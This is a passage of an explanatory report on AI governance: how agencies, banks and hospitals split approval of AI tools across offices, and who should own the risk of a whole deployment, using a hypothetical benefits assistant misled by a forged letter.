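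| Energy | Reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not sort uses by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

VA's result looks like the best in the table because VA had by far the most work to do and reported doing it. But an agency's compliance record covers only the uses that the agency itself classes as high-impact. VA had not classed its two chat tools that way, so they were not among the 90 uses.

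It is hard to judge whether the Department of Energy was right to reclassify the Copilot tools, because the entries name products rather than uses and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. The change exempted the tools from the minimum practices, but the first label may have been a mistake. The new label is correct if the laboratory's staff use Copilot to tidy up emails, but wrong if they use it to help decide who may enter a secure building.

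Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment and had generally filled in the missing safeguard information. The department had also moved a few uses out of the high-impact class. Customs and Border Protection removed an identity tool for travelers from that class without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too.

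Other changes were improvements. The department reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE gave a full account of a translation tool that its officers use in immigration interviews, though the tool had already been in use for a year. ICE also retired a system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still argued in October that the department and ICE fell short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

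The agencies reported all these figures themselves. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that some offices are unsure what to report and that the lists are never fully consistent. An approver can use an inventory to see what an agency says about a tool, but should ask for the impact assessment behind the entry.

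### What a privacy assessment asks

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment for systems that handle identifiable information about the public. The agency has to explain what information it collects and why, how it will use and secure the information, whom it will share it with, and what notice or choice people get. It must also state whether it is creating a "system of records", which is a set of files that staff search by a person's name or number. OMB wants AI impact assessments to refer to the privacy assessment where relevant.

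These questions could reveal that the benefits agency's assistant might tip off a fraud suspect by email, because a careful privacy officer who asked where the information in each draft comes from would notice the fraud flags. The forged letter would go unnoticed, because none of the law's questions is about whether a claimant's bank details are true.

A privacy approval can also seem to cover more than it does. VA had authorized its two chat tools for use with patient information. A clinician might reasonably have concluded that the department had found the tools fit for clinical work, when it had decided only that patient data could be entered into them.

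Records rules can also make errors harder to trace later. NARA advises that some records created while using AI may be "transitory", so agencies can destroy them once they no longer need them. An agency could lawfully discard the prompt and the first draft and keep only the finished letter. If the benefits agency wants to be able to investigate a wrong payment, it should decide before launch how long to keep prompts and drafts.

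### What the purchase settles

The purchasing office asks whether the price is fair, who owns the data and the software, how the vendor protects privacy and whether the agency could switch to a competitor. In M-25-22, a companion memorandum to M-25-21, OMB also encourages agencies to test AI before they award a contract. The test data should resemble the data the tool will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to them. Agencies should work out early whether a system is likely to support high-impact uses, and tell bidders what documentation they will need. Identifying those uses early is easier for a tool that reads mammograms than for an assistant whose uses are not yet known.

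In an April 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions by the Defense Department, Homeland Security, VA and the General Services Administration, involving 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the cases for variety, so the results can't be used to estimate how common problems are. Officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department described six areas of difficulty, including finding experts, writing requirements, testing the AI and predicting its cost. One Army program rejected proposals with AI license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

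Two of the cases bear directly on review of the whole system. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. Because the agency had no requirement for a chatbot, it had no stated standard to judge the chatbot by. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters and was short of time, so it used an existing contract. That choice limited what later reviewers could learn, because the contract did not allow FEMA to require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

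M-25-22 offers a partial remedy by directing agencies to bring together specialists in security, privacy, law, civil rights and other fields when they buy AI. While the agency can still change the contract, such a team could ask how the parts of a deployment will work together. But officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had trouble getting access to technical experts. Officials on VA's project to automate benefits decisions struggled even to set criteria for choosing a vendor.

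Agencies also lose what they learn from buying AI tools. FEMA found that a tool for assessing storm damage from aerial images had difficulty telling types of dwelling apart. Officials told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons from AI purchases, but all four agreed to start.

The benefits agency can most easily get the vendor's help with the forged letter before it signs the contract. It can require a test copy of the assistant, access to the logs that show which document each proposal came from, and the vendor's cooperation in repeating the tests after changes. The vendor still could not fix a payment system that accepts unconfirmed accounts, because the agency runs that system.

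## How companies and hospitals divide the same decision

Companies also split the approval of an AI tool among specialists, but they write most of the rules themselves. A company can put one executive in charge of a whole deployment without asking permission, but in most industries no rule requires it to. Banks and hospitals answer to outside supervisors, and US regulators have pressed banks since at least 2011 to have someone independent check their models.

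### What each reviewer passes on

Suppose a bank buys the benefits agency's assistant to help its staff answer customers' letters. In a typical company, the supplier first fills in a questionnaire about its security, subcontractors and data handling. The security team reviews the answers and approves the connections. Lawyers and privacy staff settle the contract and the permitted uses of personal data, and model validators test the tool's accuracy. The head of the business unit then decides whether to launch. Many companies run some of these steps in parallel, and companies outside finance often have no separate team of validators.

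| Handover | What the next reviewer receives | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to security | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Which features and connections the bank will switch on |
| Security to legal and privacy | A risk rating and a list of approved connections | What the tool does with information once it is connected |
| Legal and privacy to validation | The data and purposes that the bank allows | What busy staff will use the tool for |
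| Validation to the business unit | Accuracy results and known limitations | What happens when an error passes into another system |

The supplier may well have answered the questionnaire before the bank decided to connect the assistant to payments. The validators may have tested it only on genuine letters, because those were the letters in the archive. Nobody is hiding these facts, but the head of customer service sees a row of completed approvals and could reasonably assume that someone has tested the assistant on a forged letter. If each reviewer also passed on their assumptions, the gap would be easier to spot.

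### What researchers found inside companies

Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH conducted the study jointly from June 2024 to May 2025. The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents about selected AI systems, such as product recommenders and sales forecasting tools.

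The group's charter of AI principles formally applied to every unit, but units adopted it very unevenly. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff shared oversight, and there was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project. When something went wrong after launch, a unit might deal with it without telling the rest of the group. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues concluded that giving units this freedom could limit the group's view of system-wide risks.

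They recommend that the group set minimum standards and define who is responsible for what, while each unit stays in charge of its own tools and reports incidents. They do not recommend sending every decision to a central board because they think this would create a bottleneck. They consider it more important for the group to know where it uses AI, and who has evaluated it, than to control every use.

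The study is limited because company staff chose the systems and helped write the paper, and because the researchers did not examine code or test any model. They looked only at AI that the company had built itself, so the findings may understate the difficulty for companies that buy their tools and cannot see inside them.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, all at organizations that already used AI in their core business. Purchased tools came up often. Ten interviewees described departments that did not communicate well, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take a supplier's compliance on "blind faith". They thought that even a visit to the supplier's premises would not settle whether it complied.

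The participants disagreed about who is responsible for an AI system. Some were certain that the provider was, regardless of where it had obtained its data or components. Others thought responsibility had become unclear because so many companies contribute to a system. Participants' views seemed to depend on their jobs. People in marketing or business development tended to look to outside providers or the compliance department, while people in security and data analysis talked more about weaknesses in the system as a whole. Some departments did not want the work, which they saw as paperwork that distracted them from their main goals.

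Some participants also described reasons not to examine systems closely. Staff bonuses could depend on getting a system certified, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. FedRAMP's assessors are in a similar position because the vendors pay them. Three participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees that bring departments together, but McCormack and colleagues did not test whether these worked better. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so ten out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is among companies.

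*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) predicts more specifically that the worst-covered failures will be those where one team's AI produces an uncertain answer and another team's system treats it as fact. Iyer listed a set of failures and scored how well different kinds of engineering team would detect, contain and escalate each one. The prediction comes from this scoring, not from observing real teams, and it depends on Iyer's openly stated premise that teams building AI agents have not named an owner for the boundaries between teams.

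Iyer's main real example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare debts. The government averaged people's income over time, and an automated process treated the average as their actual earnings for each fortnight. The scheme raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts. The estimate came from simple arithmetic rather than AI, but the benefits agency's payment system could make the same mistake by treating the assistant's summary of a letter as fact.

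### Whether hospitals test on their own patients

A hospital often buys its prediction models from the company that supplies its electronic health records. The vendor will have tested a model on some hospitals' patients, but those patients may be younger or healthier than the buyer's, and their doctors may record symptoms differently. The buyer can check how accurate the model is for its own patients by running it on their records and comparing the predictions with what happened.

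In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues measured how many hospitals test predictive models locally. They used responses from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test locally, so hospitals with less money tended to depend more on the vendor's claims.

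Use has since grown. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a data brief from the federal health IT office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Most hospitals also reported that more than one group was accountable for evaluating the models, such as a committee and department heads. This may bring in more expertise, but it could also lead each group to expect another to evaluate the models. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports.

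A University of Michigan study shows why local tests are worth the trouble. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a model that the vendor Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over 38,455 hospital stays at the university's medical center, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model.

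Besides measuring the model's accuracy, the Michigan researchers counted the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not already treated in time. These patients made up only 7% of sepsis cases. That figure depends on both the model and the doctors, and a hospital could answer yes to the survey's question about accuracy without calculating it. The surveys' figures for predictive models also do not cover general chat tools like those at Veterans Affairs.

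### How banks check their models

Banks have the most developed alternative to a string of separate sign-offs, called *model risk management*. It addresses the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The current US version is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators issued in April 2026. It replaced guidance that had shaped the practice since 2011.

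A bank starts by listing the models it uses or is developing, in enough detail to understand the risk of each one and of all of them together. Someone independent then validates each important model, generally before the bank first uses it. Validators study the model's design and assumptions and compare its output with real outcomes. If a credit model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should find out why and perhaps rebuild the model. Staff keep monitoring each model after launch because customers and markets change.

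Banks commonly divide this work among *three lines of defense*. The first line is the business unit that owns and uses the model and is responsible for it day to day. The second is an independent risk team, which includes the validators. The third is the internal auditors, who generally check whether the first two are doing their jobs rather than validate the model again. Because each line has a different task, people have less reason to reduce their effort than the pairs in Cymek's experiments did. But auditors who confirm that validators followed the procedure will not find a hazard that the procedure leaves out.

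The regulators also ask for "effective challenge", which means that the people who question a model need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. FedRAMP's reviewers had the expertise and independence when they examined Microsoft's GCC High, but by 2024 so many agencies depended on the product that the reviewers had lost their standing. A bank's validator can lose it in the same way if the business unit starts using a model before it is validated. The regulators allow early use in urgent cases, and suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validation is complete.

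Vendors' models get the same treatment where possible. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still learn how the model works and monitor whether it stays accurate. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound model with accurate output can carry high risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. A bank that extends a model to a new use should analyze it afresh, which is close to what the Veterans Affairs inspectors wanted for chat tools.

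### Generative AI and combinations of models

The 2026 guidance does not cover the invented bank's assistant because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

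Regulators partly address combinations of models. They expect a bank to assess risk "both individually and in aggregate", including how models depend on one another and whether several rely on the same data or assumptions. If the mortgage model and the capital model use the same forecast of house prices, an error in the forecast will affect both. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, regulators already recognized such interactions in the 2011 guidance. Federal agencies have no equally direct instruction for the systems that an AI tool connects.

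But the guidance defines a model narrowly, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and it excludes ordinary rule-based software. Suppose the bank's assistant connects to the same six kinds of system as the benefits agency's. The document store, the email system and the payment system are not models, and the guidance excludes the assistant because it is generative. Only the fraud flags might qualify, if a statistical model produces them. The bank would then have at most one model and no pairs of models to assess, although the assistant and the six systems form 21 pairs. It could fully follow the guidance on aggregate risk without ever examining the route from documents to payments.

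Regulators have started to fill the gap for generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already raising AI in every routine examination, mostly to find out what banks were doing. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

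On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It suggests rating a use by what could go wrong, how much the bank lets the tool do and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Under this framework, the bank would worry more about the assistant's proposals to change accounts than about its letters.

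Several of the framework's suggestions would help with whole-system risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists an accountable executive, an owner for each use, and a record of which systems the tool can reach and what it can do there. Banks may also consider "interdependencies" when they rate a use. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says it does not imply that banks must total their AI risk across the bank. The OCC's reason is that AI changes existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, which banks already have to manage. This avoids creating another office with its own sign-off, but it also leaves each bank to decide whether anyone should study the combined risk.

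### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work between companies instead of between offices. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer*, which Reed and colleagues call the user, is the organization that uses the system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

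| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before use | Tests the system, reduces foreseeable risks and writes instructions | Follows the instructions; public bodies and some companies also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the training and authority to do so |
| Data | Manages the quality of training and test data | Makes sure that the input data it controls are relevant |
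| After launch | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Monitors use, keeps logs for at least six months, and suspends use and alerts the provider if it finds a risk |

The provider informs the deployer mainly through the instructions. Where relevant, the provider must also document how the AI system interacts with outside software, but it can hardly describe a payment system it has never seen. The deployer knows the payment system, but might follow every instruction without testing it together with the AI system. The duty to suspend use helps only once the deployer has reason to think there is a risk.

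A deployer can also become a provider. If a company uses a general writing assistant to judge whether people qualify for a loan, it has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. This is stricter than leaving the matter to whoever classifies the use, because the organization that made the change becomes responsible. Few staff who try a new prompt will realize that they may be giving their employer these duties.

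The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2, 2025, and its rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company planning around these duties should check the current text of the Act for the dates. In most of the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, participants expressed some uncertainty about standards or rules, and five were confused about the Act's specific effects.

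### Two thefts that traveled through connections

Companies use Drift, an AI chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients and support requests, by giving Drift a digital key to their account. In August 2025, attackers who had stolen these keys from Salesloft used them to copy records from the accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

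Salesforce's platform had let in a program that held a valid key, and Salesforce said the attackers had not exploited a flaw in the platform itself. The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, including ones that people had pasted into support requests. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its access keys in its stolen data and replaced them, though it had seen no sign of misuse.

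A customer could have vetted Drift carefully and still lost data, so the theft does not prove that anyone approved Drift carelessly. But the damage depended on choices that customers could influence, such as how much of Salesforce the key gave access to and whether support records contained passwords, and different teams usually make those choices. Cloudflare publicly accepted responsibility for the tools it chooses, even though the break-in started at a supplier.

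The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 was much larger and started inside the company. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, put the total impact at about $6.3 billion. The exchange suspected that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to get into an internal service and submit withdrawals. It had found no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked, and it promised to cover all losses.

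Binance gave a fuller account on November 3. An engineer had downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process, according to *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026). The attackers moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorizes wallet transactions. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools along the way. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026).

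Binance's account is preliminary and, as Makhana Mornings points out, does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. It is also unclear how much harder the theft would have been without the tool.

An internal AI tool is useful largely because it can reach many systems, and an intruder who takes it over may gain the same access. The invented bank's security team could ask what an intruder could do with the assistant's permissions, as well as whether outsiders can break in. At the bank, an intruder could read customers' letters and propose moving their money to new accounts. The money would move only if the employee who reviews the proposals approved the change.

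## Naming one owner for the whole deployment

The employee who approves account changes at the hypothetical bank may be the last person who can stop a theft, but does not own the risk, because that employee cannot change how the assistant works or take it out of use. The owner of a whole deployment has to be more senior, and people in several existing posts could take on the role.

### Four tests of ownership

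For a whole deployment, the definition of a risk owner becomes four tests:

- Knowledge: the owner sees test results and warnings for the assembled system, including the parts that other offices run.
- Money: the owner can pay for a repair or order another office to pay for it.
- Power: the owner can refuse to launch the tool and can stop it later.
- Answerability: the owner has to explain their decisions to someone with greater authority if harm follows.

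The head of every agency already passes the last three tests, but the head of a large agency cannot know much about one AI assistant among hundreds of systems. It is hard to find someone junior enough to know the deployment who also has the authority to change it.

### Posts that US agencies already have

An authorizing official usually has the power and the money, and could also accept AI risk, because OMB lets agency heads delegate that task to "appropriate officials". But authorizing officials mostly judge security and privacy, so they may lack some of the knowledge needed. Bill English, the chief information officer and chief AI officer at the inspector general's office of the General Services Administration, said in July 2026 that agencies cannot leave AI risk solely to cybersecurity teams (Bordoloi, 2026). An official with a wider remit would need staff who understand benefits and payments,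 and still could not give orders to the payments office.

A chief AI officer has a broader view of AI but often little time or money. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched public records from 266 federal agencies in October 2024, when an earlier OMB memorandum was in force. They found 80 named chief AI officers, 89% of whom already had another main job. About a third of agencies had asked Congress for money specifically for AI. Excluding the Defense Department, these agencies requested an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work, perhaps enough for one or two experienced specialists.

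Holding two posts also has advantages. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies had combined some of their chief technology roles. Taka Ariga, who once held several such titles, called this pragmatic for organizations that lack the authority or headcount for another executive. A chief AI officer who also runs the IT department probably controls a larger budget and knows more of the agency's systems than one who doesn't.

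The officer has the most power over high-impact uses, because refusing a waiver can take a tool out of use, as the legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. But the job also involves promoting AI. OMB wants the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, and MeriTalk quotes an April 2025 fact sheet that calls the officers "change agents and AI advocates". *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes the administration as focused on faster adoption and warns of uneven results across agencies. An officer whose superiors count new AI tools as successes may hesitate to stop a tool from being used.

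Larger agencies also have an AI governance board. OMB told them to convene one within 90 days of its 2025 memorandum (Mondaq, *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*). Boards were already common, since 37 of the 42 compliance plans that Wang and colleagues read mentioned one. Only 14 of the plans specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how these would work.

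A board may have the best chance of passing the knowledge test because it brings the specialists together. The one at the Office of Personnel Management can also suspend an ATO. A board is weakest on answerability, because if twenty members approve the assistant and money goes missing, each can blame the other nineteen. An agency could avoid this by making the chair personally answerable, but then the chair would be the owner, with the board as an adviser.

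The head of the business unit is another candidate. At the benefits agency, that would be the director of the benefits division, who has a budget, understands the work and could immediately tell caseworkers to stop using the assistant. OMB's rule on delegation allows such a person to accept AI risk, and banks already make business units responsible for their own models. But the director stands to gain from the savings and has no authority over the payment system.

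### Britain's senior responsible owner

For over two decades, British departments have had to name a *senior responsible owner* for each major project. The UK government defines this owner as the one person answerable for the project, with "yes and no authority and veto powers". The owner cannot share or delegate that accountability, although two people in a formal job share count as one. The owner is the "primary risk owner" and has to consider stopping a project that no longer makes sense. They remain accountable for past decisions after the project ends.

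Whom the owner answers to depends on the project's size. Under Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026), owners of the largest projects and others that need Treasury approval answer personally to Parliament. Owners of smaller projects answer within their department and may not receive an appointment letter. An AI assistant that a department adds to its existing software could easily fall into the smallest category.

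Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, is a real example to compare with the invented agency. *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) is the letter appointing the official in charge of modernizing services for about 20 million people. The job is full-time and lasts until the program closes, which the department plans for early 2031. The owner can approve spending of up to £5 million and answers personally to parliamentary committees.

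However, the owner may only recommend pausing or ending the program. The department has also made its chief digital and information officer accountable for designing the technical architecture, even though the architecture is part of the program's business case. Both limits are reasonable because stopping services for millions of people is too large a decision for one official and the architecture needs an expert. But the owner must still answer for more than they control. The owner of the benefits agency's assistant would at least need the power to switch off proposals for new bank accounts without waiting for a board to meet.

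Owners have also changed often. *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government*, an older Civil Service World article on findings by Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that only four of 73 long-running major projects had kept the same owner. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a defense minister's written answer to Parliament, reports that owners of major defense programs had spent an average of half a year in post in 2015/16 and 2.1 years in 2024/25. An owner who arrives after launch may have to answer for connections that a predecessor approved. These figures do not show whether projects with a single owner do better than others.

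Handovers matter more for AI tools than for bridges. According to the Scottish Government's *Senior Responsible Owner*, the owner passes accountability to a business owner once a service is live. For an AI assistant, this handover happens when caseworkers start to trust the tool and thieves probe it for weaknesses. The new owner therefore needs the power to stop the tool and a full account of earlier warnings.

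### Australia's use case owners

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets out two kinds of owner in its *Standard for accountability*. *Accountable officials* answer for how their agency carries out the government's AI policy, and each AI use that the policy covers has an *accountable use case owner*. The use case owner has to assess the use's impact, monitor it and reassess when necessary. The agency's register lists each use's risk rating and its owner's name and email address, and the agency sends the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

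An approver would find the register useful for checking quickly who owns a deployment, though it may list two owners. Australia recommends that agencies consider splitting accountability for an AI use between roles, such as business and technology. At its Digital Transformation Agency, the owner of the IT system and the executive sponsor of the AI use share responsibility for safe implementation. Splitting accountability makes it more likely that someone responsible understands the technology, but it is clearer whom to blame under Britain's rule against sharing.

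The benefits agency also has to decide what counts as one use. Under Digital Transformation Agency policy, it can treat a tool with several uses as a single complex case, with safeguards that match the highest risk, or appoint a separate owner for each use. If it chose separate owners for summaries, letters and payment proposals, it could miss the risk from the forged letter again, because the false bank account passes from a summary into a proposal.

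### Senior managers in British banks

British financial regulation adds personal penalties. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

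In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, used these powers to fine TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a move to a new IT platform that had locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised its main IT supplier. It can therefore hold the executive in charge of a large technical change responsible even when a supplier does much of the work. One fine cannot show whether the threat of penalties makes such failures rarer or mainly leads managers to keep more paperwork.

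The regime also divides responsibility by business area. At the hypothetical bank, the assistant passes information from customer service to payments, and two senior managers might each think the other is responsible for that link.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Knowledge of the whole | Money for repairs | Power to refuse or stop | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Mostly security and privacy | Usually, for the system itself | Strong for the system itself | Personal |
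| Chief AI officer | Good on AI, weaker on connected systems | Often little | Strongest for high-impact uses | Personal |
| AI governance board | Potentially the best | Depends on its members | Varies by agency | Spread across members |
| Business head | Good on the work, weaker on the technology | Usually | Strong within the division | Personal |
| Senior responsible owner | Good while the project lasts | Up to a set limit | May only recommend stopping, in the benefits program | Personal, sometimes to Parliament |
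| Australian use case owner | Must have or be able to get the expertise | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | Personal or shared |
| Senior manager in a British bank | Good within one area | Usually | Strong within that area | Personal, with possible fines |

No candidate passes all four tests in every organization. The British senior responsible owner probably comes closest, if the owner can stop the tool and stays on after launch. The benefits agency could give the role to the lowest-ranking executive who has authority over both the benefits division and the payments office, perhaps the deputy head for operations. That executive would need a full-time deputy who knows the deployment in detail, much as a British owner has a project director. The chief AI officer could then question the plan instead of having to defend it.

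### A table of risks and offices

Before appointing an owner, the agency can find out which risks its offices already own. Staff write each risk as a specific harm and send the list to every office. Each office marks the risks it checks and the risks it would answer for. The offices should reply separately, because an office that sees another's claim of ownership may defer to it.

"Owns" goes in the table only if the office passes all four tests for that risk. An office that would take the blame but cannot order a repair gets "checks" instead. The agency's results might look like this:

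| Risk | Security | Privacy | AI office | Benefits division | Payments office | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a caseworker's stolen password | Owns | – | – | Checks | – | 1 |
| A letter contains another claimant's details | – | Owns | Owns | Checks | – | 2 |
| A summary leaves out important evidence | – | – | Owns | Owns | – | 2 |
| A forged letter redirects a payment | – | – | Checks | Checks | Checks | 0 |
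| An email tips off a fraud suspect | – | Checks | – | Checks | – | 0 |
| A new version of the model makes more errors | Checks | – | Owns | – | – | 1 |

The last column counts how many times "owns" appears in the row. A zero means no office owns the risk, even if several check part of it. Three offices have a check relevant to the forged letter, but the thief can still get paid when all three checks succeed.

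The agency should also choose a single owner for any row that has two. For example, the privacy and AI offices would both be responsible for a letter that contains another claimant's details, so each might expect the other to fix the problem. The agency should name the office that can order the repair sooner, perhaps the AI office, and record the other as a checker.

A risk with no owner can go to an office that has the means to manage it. For example, the payments office might take on the risk from the forged letter if it has the authority to hold payments to new accounts. The owner of the whole deployment should take on all remaining risks, including those nobody has listed, because otherwise the table would cover only the hazards that staff had already thought of.

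### Override rights, records and contracts

Recent proposals would give an owner more to work with. In his April 2026 commentary for Nextgov, Arthur Sidney calls for three things:

- Explicit override rights, so that someone in the agency can halt or narrow the use of a tool without first going through several internal reviews.
- A record of who approved the tool, what limits they set, what changed afterwards and who chose to keep relying on it.
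- Contracts that secure the agency's access to logs, test information and usable explanations, notice of changes, and the right to intervene.

Override rights give the owner power, good contracts give the owner knowledge, and a decision record makes it harder for the owner to avoid answering for decisions afterwards, but none of the three provides money. Sidney argues for the idea but does not test it. Still, a record and a contract clause cost little compared with a wrong payment to thousands of claimants.

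In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) wants governments to map the roles of everyone involved in a general-purpose AI system, from developers and the firms that integrate it to the agency's policy, security, legal and audit staff. Each high-impact project would have a plan that assigns accountability and explains how people can override the AI. Xavier argues that governments cannot shift their public responsibility onto vendors. The paper does not test the framework. A map of roles could leave each participant owning only part of the risk, but it would still help an owner work out whom to ask for what.

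An owner might also hope to rely on outside auditors. Six large AI companies promised to hire them when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an auditor would assess whether a developer's own controls work. These controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The companies are also supposed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.

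That does not include a customer's assembled system. In the forged letter case, the assistant uses only the access that the benefits agency gave it, so an auditor could find no fault with any of the developer's controls. The owner could still learn something from the findings about the model behind the assistant, and the agency could ask for them in its contract, though it may have to wait. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for completing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

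### Scapegoats, bottlenecks and advocates

A single owner makes a convenient scapegoat. If the thief gets paid, the agency can dismiss the deputy head and change nothing else. Fear of blame can also keep problems hidden. In a 2023 report on failing government programs, British members of Parliament warned that people "may be afraid to report problems in a timely and honest way" (Civil Service World, *Honesty needed over problematic major projects, PAC says*). The report drew on evidence from four senior responsible owners.

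The British banking rule offers a partial answer, because it penalizes managers for failing to take reasonable steps rather than for every bad result. An agency could adopt the same standard and use Sidney's decision record to apply it. If the owner asked for money to test the payment route and the agency head refused, the record should show that. Naming an owner does not excuse anyone else, such as a payments manager who ignored a series of suspicious account changes.

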